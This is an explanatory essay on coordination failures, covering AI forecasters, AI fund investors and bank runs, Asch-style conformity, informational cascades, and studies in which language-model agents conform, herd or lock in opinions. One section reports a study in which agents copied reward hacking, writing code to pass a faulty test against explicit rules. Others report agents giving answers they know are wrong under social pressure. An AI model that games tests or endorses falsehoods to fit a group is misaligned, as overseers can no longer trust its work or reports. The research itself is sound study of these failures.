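The newest models in *Machine Spirits* date from the second half of 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with later ones. Related studies have used somewhat newer models, but in different tasks. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) warned GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, to varying degrees, that markets can reinforce themselves, then had them forecast prices during past booms and crashes, including the dot-com bubble. This design tests whether the warning improves forecasts, but it can't produce a bubble because the forecasts don't affect past prices.

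*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models into a simulated market with random traders. When the agents shared accurate information, their agreement helped correct the price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models converged on the competitive price less well than people do in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers. Neither result is much evidence of how a newer model would forecast alongside trend-followers.

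Newer models would probably all forecast 60 among their own copies, as the strongest ones already did. In a mixed market, they would face the same payoffs as Gemini-3-Flash, and a more capable model should notice sooner when forecasting 60 earns nothing. Whether 60 earns nothing depends on how many trend-followers are in the market. Bubbles formed in about half of the markets with two trend-followers out of six models and in all of those with five, but Saxena and colleagues didn't test three or four, and the two kinds of market also contained different models.

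## AI investors deciding whether to leave a fund

Investors in a fund may have to decide whether to leave before they see what anyone else does, unlike forecasters who can watch a price rise. These investors may withdraw their money even when they know the fund can pay.

Suppose fifty people each own a share of a fund, worth 1 today. Thirty of them can leave now, and the other twenty always stay. To pay the leavers, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, so it gives up 1.25 worth of assets for every 1 it raises. If ten people leave, it sells 12.5, and the remaining 37.5 has to cover forty shares, or 0.94 each. The fund then multiplies what is left by 2θ, where θ measures the health of its investments on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who stays while W others leave receives

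2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

These numbers come from Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, who tested AI investors on this problem.

| Health of the fund (θ) | Staying pays, if nobody else leaves | Staying pays, if all 29 others leave | Leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1 |

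If the fund's health is below 0.5, every investor should leave whatever the others do, and if it is above about 0.76, every investor should stay. Withdrawals are strategic complements, so between these values an investor should stay if the others stay and leave if they leave. "All stay" and "all leave" are therefore both equilibria. In Morris and Shin's rule for mixing truth and expectation, common knowledge of the truth was enough to make everyone act on it, but in this range common knowledge of the fund's health doesn't determine whether investors stay or leave.

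Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described the same problem for banks in 1983. Real bank runs seldom result only from depositors' beliefs about one another. In March 2023, depositors asked Silicon Valley Bank for more than $40 billion in a single day, but rising interest rates had also cut the value of many banks' assets. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, interpret the evidence from that episode as showing that social media amplified and coordinated the run rather than causing it on its own.

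### How small errors leave only one equilibrium

With two equilibria, theory can't predict whether a run will happen. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way around this in 1993 with the theory of global games, and Morris and Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998. In a global game, each investor gets only a private estimate of the fund's health, with a small random error.

The simplest case has two investors. Leaving pays 1. Staying pays v if the other investor stays and v − 0.5 if the other leaves. If both know v exactly, both staying and both leaving are equilibria whenever v is between 1 and 1.5.

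Suppose each investor gets a private estimate of v, having had no idea of v beforehand. An investor whose estimate is below 1 leaves, since staying isn't worth it even if the other stays. If her estimate is just above 1, the other investor's is about as likely to be lower than hers as higher, so there is roughly an even chance that his is below 1 and he leaves. Staying is then worth at most about 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so she leaves too. This raises the estimate below which everybody leaves, and the argument repeats. At an estimate of 1.1, staying is worth at most 0.85, so investors with that estimate also leave.

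The same reasoning works downwards from 1.5, above which everybody stays. An investor with an estimate of 1.5 sees at least an even chance that the other will stay, so staying is worth at least 1.25 to her. The two arguments meet at the estimate where an even chance of company makes staying worth exactly 1:

v − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which gives v = 1.25

*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) describes the general version. One series of cutoffs starts from the most optimistic beliefs about others and another from the most pessimistic, and both converge on the same number.

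Suppose the true v is 1.2 and no estimate is off by more than 0.02. Both investors leave, although both know that staying together would pay more. An investor with an estimate of 1.2 knows that v is at least 1.18. She also knows that the other's estimate is at least 1.16, so she knows he knows that v is at least 1.14. Each further order of belief lowers this bound by another 0.04, and at the sixth order it falls below 1. The run starts from that sixth-order doubt, even though neither investor doubts the fund.

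In the fund with thirty active investors, an investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know how it ranks among the thirty, so to her any number of other leavers from 0 to 29 is equally likely. The fraction in the formula averages 0.874 over those thirty possibilities, so she is indifferent between leaving and staying when 2θ × 0.874 = 1, or θ = 0.572. If the errors are small, nearly everyone leaves when θ is below 0.572 and stays when it is above.

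The prediction depends on what the theorist assumes about the estimates. Rajan and Ruaño object that people in a real run learn from official statements, private contacts and posts that the run set off, and that small mistakes in describing this information can change the prediction.

### People coordinated better on a number they all saw

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested the theory on people in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 participants. Participants chose between option A, which paid a fixed amount, and option B, which paid Y points if enough of the 15 chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In most sessions, nine people had to choose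 B when Y was 44, and five when Y was 60.

In the experiment, B represented an attack on a currency, but here A is like leaving the fund and B is like staying in it. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each person saw a private hint within 10 points of Y.

| | A pays 20 | A pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff that would be best for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Cutoff predicted for private hints | 41.8 | 66.0 |
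| Average cutoff, everyone saw Y | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Average cutoff, private hints | 42.0 | 57.0 |

(The table covers sessions with the payoffs described above and participants new to the game, and uses their later rounds.)

With a fixed payment of 20, the theory predicted behaviour with private hints almost perfectly, but with 50, people chose B far more readily than it predicted. When everyone saw Y, any cutoff up to 76 could have been an equilibrium. The theory therefore allowed erratic results, but in 24 of 26 cases a single value of Y separated every failure of B from every success. Shared information also moved people towards the cutoff that was best for the group. Heinemann and colleagues could explain these choices fairly well by assuming that each person thought each of the others had about a two-thirds chance of choosing B, though they arrived at that figure after seeing the data.

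The participants played eight rounds of ten decisions at each fixed payment, and after each round they saw how many people had chosen B. Real investors may not get this practice and feedback. The groups that saw Y made fewer choices they could regret than the groups with hints, but only from the second round on, so shared knowledge seems to have helped mainly by making it easier to learn what the others would do.

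### Thirty copies of one model, given the same facts

Anand and colleagues chose R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the fund problem because they could read its full reasoning text. Each of the thirty active investors was a separate call to the model. The researchers put the payoff formula and all the numbers in the prompt and asked for a one-word answer, "redeem" or "stay". They set the model's randomness to zero, tested 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1, and ran everything three times. The investors had no earlier rounds to learn from.

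The model reasoned correctly about how the fund worked. When it was the only active investor, it switched from leaving to staying at around θ = 0.5, the correct point. In groups, it also correctly calculated in its reasoning texts how many others would have to leave before staying became a mistake. At θ = 0.55 the correct number is 13.3, and in a version of the game with a risk of default, the model's answers averaged 13.6. At almost every other value of θ, its answers matched the correct number exactly.

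All thirty investors left when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above the upper limit. Between those values, some left and some stayed. Such a split can't be an equilibrium, because somebody has always misjudged the others. For example, when θ is 0.55 and fifteen leave, those who stay get 0.98 and should have left. If only ten leave, those who stay get 1.03, and the ten should have stayed.

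To find out why the investors split, Anand and colleagues had a separate language model read each investor's reasoning, identify the belief about others that decided the choice, and sort these beliefs into types. At θ = 0.55, investors stayed if they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. They left if they expected the others to play safe, gave leaving and staying equal odds, or considered only the worst case. As θ rose, more investors expected this best outcome.

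This pattern fits someone who knows the right number and acts on what she expects other people to do, but the method may make the pattern look tidier than it was. The model that read the texts was also given each investor's final decision, a list of standard beliefs to sort them into, and the instruction that every investor "ultimately commits to ONE belief". A reader who knows that an investor left will tend to find a pessimistic belief in a text that considers several. The evidence that the investors weren't confused about the payoffs is stronger than the evidence about exactly what they believed.

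The investors disagreed even though they were the same model with the same prompt. Anand and colleagues attribute the differences to tiny numerical variations between runs, which tipped the reasoning one way or the other because the problem has more than one defensible answer. The results only partly support the common worry that copies of one AI adviser will all sell together. They did so when the facts dictated the choice, but not when it depended on what the others would do.

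The prompt didn't tell the investors that the others were copies of the same model. A model that knew this might stay, reasoning that copies choose alike and so will either all stay or all leave. But staying would be safe only if nearly all the copies reasoned that way, and copies that had just disagreed about one another might disagree about this too. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with a prompt that tells the investors they are copies.

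### Less exact knowledge, more agreement

Anand and colleagues then hid θ and gave each investor a private estimate of it. When the estimates were within 0.01 of the truth, the group switched sharply from leaving to staying at a value of θ near the predicted 0.572. The wide range of split decisions almost disappeared, even though each investor knew slightly less about the fund.

When the errors could be as large as 0.05, the investors split again over a wider range, as the theory predicts, because some estimates fall below the cutoff and others above it. At θ = 0.55, 16 of the 30 left, while the formula predicts 21 or 22. This fit is looser than the paper's general description suggests, although a single draw of thirty estimates can differ from the prediction by a few either way. All thirty texts now expressed the same belief, that other investors would leave if their estimates were below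 some cutoff.

Unlike R1, people had agreed more when they all saw the same number. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people could learn from round to round and R1 couldn't. But R1 may also have had help, because the prompt for private estimates describes the errors exactly as a textbook on global games would, and the theory is named in some of the reasoning texts. In the textbook, that problem has one solution and the problem with shared facts has two. Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement under shared facts shows that the model wasn't just retrieving known solutions. That is reasonable for the shared facts, but retrieval would explain the agreement under private estimates very well.

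If this is right, the investors converged because the prompt described the errors, and real investors don't receive such a description. Anand and colleagues tested two other prompts with shared facts. When an everyday story about a fund replaced the formula, the model behaved much as before. When the prompt left out the fund and used the labels "Action A" and "Action B", fewer investors left. They didn't test the everyday story with private estimates, but they expect that beliefs would vary more in that case if the prompt didn't explain the errors.

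There are few results from other models. A 2025 draft of *Ex Machina* tested two OpenAI models, 4o-mini and o3-mini. When raising 1 cost the fund only 1.05 in assets, o3-mini's withdrawals stopped almost in one step at about 0.51. At that cost there are two equilibria only between 0.5 and 0.54, so the investors had hardly any room to disagree, and the sharp switch is little evidence of good coordination. When raising 1 cost 1.35, there were two equilibria between 0.5 and 0.97, and o3-mini's withdrawals tailed off noisily between about 0.6 and 0.85.

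### Programs that learned to fear default

*Ex Machina* also tested Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners that Dou and colleagues had put into trading markets. Thirty of them played the fund game 500,000 times. With shared facts and no risk of default, they coordinated better than R1, all leaving below about 0.558 and all staying above it. That cutoff is the best reply for someone who thinks each of the others is tossing a coin, as a level-1 player does in the guessing game, although the programs don't model the other players.

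Anand and colleagues then made θ the probability that the fund paid anything to investors who stayed, where before it had scaled the return. With θ = 0.8 and nobody leaving, an investor who stayed had previously received 1.6 for certain and now had an 80% chance of 2 and a 20% chance of nothing, which is the same on average. R1 calculated the average and behaved as before. The Q-learning programs began leaving even when θ was well above 0.77, the threshold above which staying is better whatever the others do.

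The cause is how the programs learn. After each round, a program keeps 90% of its old estimate for the action it took and adds 10% of what it just received. Suppose its estimate for staying at θ = 0.8 is 1.6. Five defaults in a row bring this down to 0.94, below the 1 it always gets by leaving, so it starts to leave. A run of five has a chance of about one in 3,000, but the program faces each level of health thousands of times. Staying is still worth 1.6, but the program can now correct its estimate only when it experiments, which it does less and less as training goes on. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

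In the 2025 draft, a single program with no other active investors also left too often when default was possible, so beliefs about other investors don't explain the excess withdrawals. Publishing the fund's health or guaranteeing that others would stay would not help much, though an observer who saw only the mass withdrawals might well take them for a panic and try either. Reducing the loss from default did help. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the programs no longer left at values of θ where staying was always better.

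### Newer models in a bank run

R1-0528 dates from 2025. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven models available in September 2026 on a simulated bank with 15 depositors, all copies of the same model. A depositor who withdraws gets 1, and one who waits until the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The game lasts twelve rounds, but the depositors don't know this. They see the bank's accounts and the last round's withdrawals but can't talk to one another.

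The bank could have paid everyone who waited, but it failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%). It failed in all five runs with each of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-flash, and in none of the five with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash lost all five runs of a similar game in which lenders decide whether to renew a loan, so its result here doesn't show that it trusts its copies in general.

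The design probably made failure more likely, because depositors stated a probability of withdrawing each round instead of choosing whether to withdraw, and the simulation drew the action at random. Given its finances, the bank could survive about eight withdrawals but not nine. If every depositor stated only 10% in every round, more than two-thirds of them would be gone by the end, and the bank would fail about nine times in ten. A bank could therefore fail without any depositor ever thinking that withdrawing was the better choice. The random draws can't fully explain the failures, because the stated probabilities climbed towards 53% as the runs went on. But chance withdrawals in the early rounds may have given the depositors something to react to, and the prompt included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk".

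Fu and colleagues also let depositors form coalitions whose members promised to leave their money in, and the simulation enforced the promise. The failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Part of that drop is automatic, because money that can't be withdrawn can't contribute to a run. The depositors who hadn't joined are more informative because they could still withdraw, and their stated probability of doing so stayed near 20%. In a related version where the bank asked for the promises, one Claude Sonnet 5 depositor put its chance of withdrawing at 5% and cited the amount that others had committed. This is consistent with the depositor having worried about what the others would do. However, the bank's accounts also looked healthier by then, which would have reassured a depositor who considered only the accounts.

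Even with the coalitions, GPT-5.6 Terra lost all five banks and GPT-5.6 Sol lost four, while the other five models saved every one. Groups that committed more money early also succeeded more often. Across the three games that Fu and colleagues ran and the different kinds of commitment, groups that had committed more than 45% of their money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% for groups that had committed 10% or less.

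## Groups that endorse an answer their members know is wrong

People say things in a group that they wouldn't say alone, often even when, unlike investors, they have no money at stake. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on this. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds these others unanimously gave a wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end, so he heard most of their answers before giving his own.

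In ordinary circumstances, people matching the lines in Asch's experiment get fewer than 1% wrong, but his 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, and some did nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how psychologists retell their classic findings, argues that most accounts play down this independence.

The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with about 200 participants, each of whom sat among five confederates. The participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. Earlier experiments with payments had produced mixed results. People who still gave the group's wrong answer when paid for correct ones were either willing to give up a franc to agree with strangers or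 trusted the strangers' judgment more than their own.

In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational conformity, which means taking other people's answers as evidence about the fact, from normative conformity, which means giving the answer others expect, for example to win their favour or avoid ridicule. Only normative conformity can make someone say what she knows is false, and it depends on what she believes other people think. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that it would weaken when nobody could tell who had given which answer.

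### Evidence or approval

It can be reasonable for a subject to treat the others' answers as evidence. Suppose everyone in the room picks the right line 99% of the time and makes mistakes independently. If one other person disagrees with the subject, the two are equally likely to be right. If two others agree with each other against him, the odds are 99 to 1 that he is wrong.

Asch's subjects mostly trusted their own eyes. They gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did. Larger majorities had little further effect, and the figure for 15 people was 31.2%. If the subjects had treated the others as independent witnesses, fifteen should have convinced them much more than three. They may have doubted that the later speakers were judging for themselves, or disagreeing with three people may be about as uncomfortable as disagreeing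 with fifteen.

In interviews afterwards, some subjects said they had decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others hadn't wanted to spoil Asch's results, or took the disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide. Many who went along suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, or had been fooled by an optical illusion. Like the woman who is sure the number is 100 but plays 60, they joined others they thought might well be mistaken.

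Asch also gave some subjects a partner who disagreed with the majority. Errors fell to a quarter of their usual level when the partner answered correctly, and to 9% when his answer was even further from the truth than the majority's. A partner who was wrong gave no evidence for the right line, so he probably helped by showing that the group could tolerate disagreement, though he also gave the subject a reason to doubt the majority.

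Only one person in each session was free to answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a real group would agree on the wrong line. Asch's figures suggest it almost never would. Suppose seven honest people answer in turn, the first makes a slip (a chance of at most 1%), and each of the others follows a unanimous wrong answer as often as Asch's subjects did. The second person repeats the error 3.6% of the time, the third 13.6%, the fourth 31.8% and the rest about 35% each. The chance that all seven give the wrong answer is less than one in a million. So when a whole group endorses an answer its members can see is false, something other than a chance slip has usually introduced it, such as an old custom or planted answers.

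### When nobody knows the answer

Mistakes spread more easily when people don't know the answer. In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how mistakes can spread even among people who reason correctly, a process they called an informational cascade.

Suppose one of two restaurants is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Every diner has read one review, and each review has a two-thirds chance of being right. The diners choose in turn and can see where earlier diners went, but not what they read. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a diner follows her own review.

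The first diner follows her review and goes to A. The second also goes to A, which shows that his review favoured A, because otherwise the evidence would have been balanced and he would have gone to B. The third diner's review favours B. By Bayes' rule, each review for A doubles the odds that A is better, and each review for B halves them:

1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

The odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of A, so the third diner ignores his own review and goes there. The fourth knows that the third would have gone to A whatever he had read, so she learns nothing from his choice. She and everyone after her are in the same position as he was, so they all go to A.

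The first two reviews are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two diners are in the same position as the first two. The queue forms at the worse restaurant with probability 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five. If a hundred diners had shared their reviews, most of the reviews would have favored the worse restaurant less than one time in a thousand.

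This failure calls for a different remedy, because the diners don't know the truth. Everyone in the wrong queue believes she has chosen the better restaurant, and would leave if someone reliable privately told her otherwise. The queue is also easy to disturb because, however long it gets, it depends on two reviews. One more published review in favour of B would be enough to make the next diner follow her own review again. More evidence about the lines would not have helped those of Asch's subjects who could already see which one matched.

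### What Saudi men thought other men thought

Beliefs about other people's views can keep a whole group from changing its behavior, even without planted answers. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied whether married men in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home. By custom, husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives took a job.

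Researchers surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in his session agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and nearly three-quarters guessed too low. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, or at least underestimate how many share their own.

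Bursztyn and colleagues then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who hadn't. Several months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The difference in how many wives had such a job was too small to rule out chance.

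Whether women should work is a question of opinion, so these men weren't acting against a fact they knew about the world. Each man knew his own view but was wrong about his neighbours' views, so his mistake was in a second-order belief. In the earlier example where everyone acted on 59.5, the mistake was at the third order, where a survey of opinions wouldn't have found it. The Saudi men's mistake was easier to find and correct, since that took one question and one number.

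The men might also have treated the number as evidence. A man who hears that most of his neighbours approve may conclude that a job outside the home is safer or more respectable than he had thought, which would be informational conformity. But most of the men already approved, so there were few outright opponents to persuade.

Franzen and Mader's experiment suggests how such a mistake can last. Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects political questions, again after confederates had answered. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. Across five political questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. Anyone who took what people said aloud as their private opinion could have been badly wrong, and would then have had a reason to keep quiet too.

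### Models that answer correctly on their own

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Asch's experiment for 12 open-weight models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that can read images. Each image showed a reference (a line, a colour or a box of dots) and two options, one of which matched it. They kept only images that the model always got right on its own. They then showed the model up to ten invented answers, all wrong, and said they came from other participants.

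Every model became more likely to give the wrong answer, and some gave it almost every time. Most models conformed more as the majority grew, but in a few of the larger models conformity leveled off once the majority reached a moderate size, as it does in people.

A language model continues text, so ten lines ending in "B" might make "B" the likely next letter whatever the image shows. Bellina and colleagues argue against this explanation because a few correct replies in the list sharply reduced the effect and an even split almost removed it. But a model that copied the more common letter would behave the same way. Their better evidence is that the same wrong letters had more influence when the prompt attributed them to scientists or judges, and less when it attributed them to children or chatbots, which simple repetition can't explain.

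The models also conformed more on difficult images, although they had answered those correctly too. This conformity looks informational, since the others' answers are more useful when it is hard to see which option matches. However, a model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect on how much it conformed. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that models follow a majority more readily when they are uncertain. The two findings may be compatible, because Bellina and colleagues had removed every image on which a model was likely to be uncertain.

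Bellina and colleagues also tested Deutsch and Gerard's prediction by telling the models either that the other participants would see their answer or that it would stay private. Most models conformed more when the answer was public. An audience adds no information about the image, so the extra conformity isn't learning. But the models returned only a single letter, and the study didn't ask them which option they thought was correct or what they thought the audience wanted. A model could also behave this way because its training data included many stories in which people go along with a group in public.

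### The same vote, with and without names

Bito and colleagues used a question with no right answer, so that other people's opinions would be less useful as evidence. They told the model that it was one of 20 people at a meeting voting on whether to display an apple or a banana, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. They changed one detail at a time and ran each version 120 times on six models.

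| First version | Second version | Models that followed their colleagues more in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Named ballot | 4 of 6 |
| Named vote doesn't count in a performance review | Named vote does count | 5 of 6 |
| Colleagues are temporary | Colleagues will keep working together | 4 of 6 |
| Colleagues haven't seen the room | Colleagues have seen its walls and lighting | 5 of 6 |

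The first three rows concern normative conformity and the last concerns informational conformity. The models differed a lot. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot by itself but conformed much more when the vote would count in its review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't react to any of the conditions. The 70B version of Llama already followed its colleagues every time in a named ballot, so it couldn't conform more.

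Naming the voters gives a model no information about which fruit looks better, so a model that changes its vote when voters are named is responding to how others will see it. This comes closer than Bellina and colleagues' main experiment to acting on beliefs about what others think. But a model that votes for the banana isn't endorsing a falsehood, and its "private preference" was only text in the prompt. Giving way to colleagues on a choice of fruit is also reasonable, and a model that did so might still refuse to call a short line long.

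Bito and colleagues looked inside the larger Llama model for signs that the two kinds of conformity work differently. They measured how its internal state changed when the ballot became public and when the colleagues in the prompt became better informed. Up to about the 25th layer, the two changes pointed in different directions. Separate mechanisms would produce this difference, but one prompt was about ballots and the other about walls and lighting. Unrelated wording might well change the early layers differently even if the model had only one mechanism for agreeing with people.

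### Populations that lock in an opinion

The other participants in these experiments were invented, but De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) let models respond to one another in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Each population had 50 copies of one model, each supporting one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt didn't include their own previous answer. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

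One formula described nearly all the results. If m is the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, an agent chooses A with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures their leaning towards A. The next table applies the formula to two invented cases, both with β = 2.

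| Current support for A | Chance that an agent picks A, if h = 0.2 | Chance that an agent picks A, if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 77% |
| 25% | 23% | 31% |
| 10% | 8% | 12% |

Agents with h = 0.2 and agents with h = 0.3 both lean clearly towards A when opinion is evenly split. If only 10% support A, the agents with h = 0.2 choose it less than 10% of the time, so its support shrinks further and the population settles at about 94% for B. The agents with h = 0.3 choose A slightly more than 10% of the time, so its support grows until it takes over. Below a threshold of h = 0.27, a population can stay for a long time with the opinion its members lean against.

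More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell on the vulnerable side of this boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. For example, Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", almost every run ended with that opinion. Adding 35 agents that always supported it could also shift a population of 50 towards it, and the population stayed there after the researchers removed the added agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can also overturn individual preferences to a degree that depends on the number of agents.

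De Marzo and colleagues describe these as populations of individually aligned agents that become misaligned together. They inferred the agents' preferences from their behavior when the others were evenly split, rather than from what each agent said alone. Most of the pairs of options were matters of opinion, such as cats or dogs, so this isn't evidence that agents gave up facts they knew.

The curve isn't evidence that the agents hold beliefs about one another's beliefs either, because a population of imitators could produce the same curve as a population of normative conformists. The formula originally described magnets, whose atoms align with one another without any beliefs. The prompt also gave the agents nothing to gain by agreeing, unlike Keynes's investor, who follows the crowd because her profit depends on it. The agents may only have been continuing a list.

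### Songs that become popular by being popular

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people listened to unknown songs and could download them. Some participants were placed in one of several separate "worlds" and saw how often others in their world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 13 language models and 168,480 agents in total.

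Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one world of 1,440 agents showed no recommendation counts, which measured each song's appeal when agents judged independently. Eight worlds of 720 agents showed how many recommendations each song had so far, and another eight also listed the most recommended songs first.

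The counts changed the results for every model. When agents saw only the counts, their recommendations moved on average about nine times as far from independent judgment as human downloads had. When the list was also sorted by popularity, they moved about four times as far. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index herded less. With the sorted list, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far as people had. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices with the sorted list predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

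People's cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. With an ordered list, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. For the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the models' cascades generally didn't correct themselves, although they might have over a longer run.

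The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with humans is loose. People heard music and chose how much to sample, whereas the agents read exactly four sets of lyrics. People downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents decided whether to recommend songs to others. Someone who recommends a song has to guess what other people like, and popularity counts are good evidence of that. The agents may therefore have had a better reason to follow the counts than the people did.

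This makes the experiment more like the queue outside the restaurant than Asch's classroom. An agent that has read only titles doesn't know which songs are good, so it makes sense to start with those that others recommended. Their counts can then grow even if every agent judges the lyrics honestly, because agents can't recommend a song they haven't opened. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, herding fell but didn't disappear. Every reasoning log from one model, DeepSeek-R1, included a mention of popularity. The model therefore registered the counts, but we can't tell from this whether it used them as evidence of quality, as a guide to other people's tastes or as something to agree with.

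### Copying a forbidden shortcut

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents copied cheating that they knew was against the rules. Each programming problem had one faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

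Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the teammate's code supplies a method that works. Neither explanation requires an agent to have beliefs about what its teammates think. An agent can infer from the label what the checking system will let through. When agents saw no teammate's work but read one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which fits the second explanation better than the first. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

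### Asking agents what they think the others believe

Bursztyn and colleagues asked each man for his own view and for his estimate of other men's views. The experiments with language models mostly recorded what agents did, and sometimes their reasoning. Asking the agents both questions would distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior.

| Why the agent gives the group's wrong answer | Its own answer, asked in private | Its estimate of the others' private answers | What should change its public answer |
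|---|---|---|---|
| It copies what is in front of it | Whatever it has just seen | It may have none | Hiding the others' answers |
| It thinks the others know better | Wrong | Mostly wrong | Better evidence about the fact |
| It wants to fit in with people who are really mistaken | Right | Mostly wrong, which is accurate | A secret ballot |
| It wants to fit in with people who privately agree with it | Right | Mostly wrong, which is a mistake | A secret ballot, or the true private answers |

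Only the last row describes a group that endorses something all its members know is wrong. To identify such a group, researchers would have to ask every member, because an agent in the third row gives the same answers to both questions as an agent in the last row. The experiments by Bellina and colleagues and by Bito and colleagues can't produce this case because their invented participants had no private views. A population like De Marzo and colleagues' could, if the agents started with wrong public answers and argued over a fact that each gets right alone.

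Language models are easier than people to question about what they think others believe. Asking a person to guess his neighbours' views may change how he behaves, because it makes him think about them. With a language model, a researcher can copy the agent mid-task, question one copy and let the other carry on undisturbed. The researcher would still need to check the answers against behaviour, since a model's stated reasons don't always match what it does.

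Publishing the private answers is a weak test with language models because it doesn't distinguish agents that conform only in public from agents that copy any majority they read about. If researchers told 50 agents that 45 of them privately favoured the right answer, both kinds would switch to it. A secret ballot before the announcement would separate them, because agents that conform only in public would already give the right answer, while imitators would still repeat the wrong one.

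## Designing and testing systems of many AI agents

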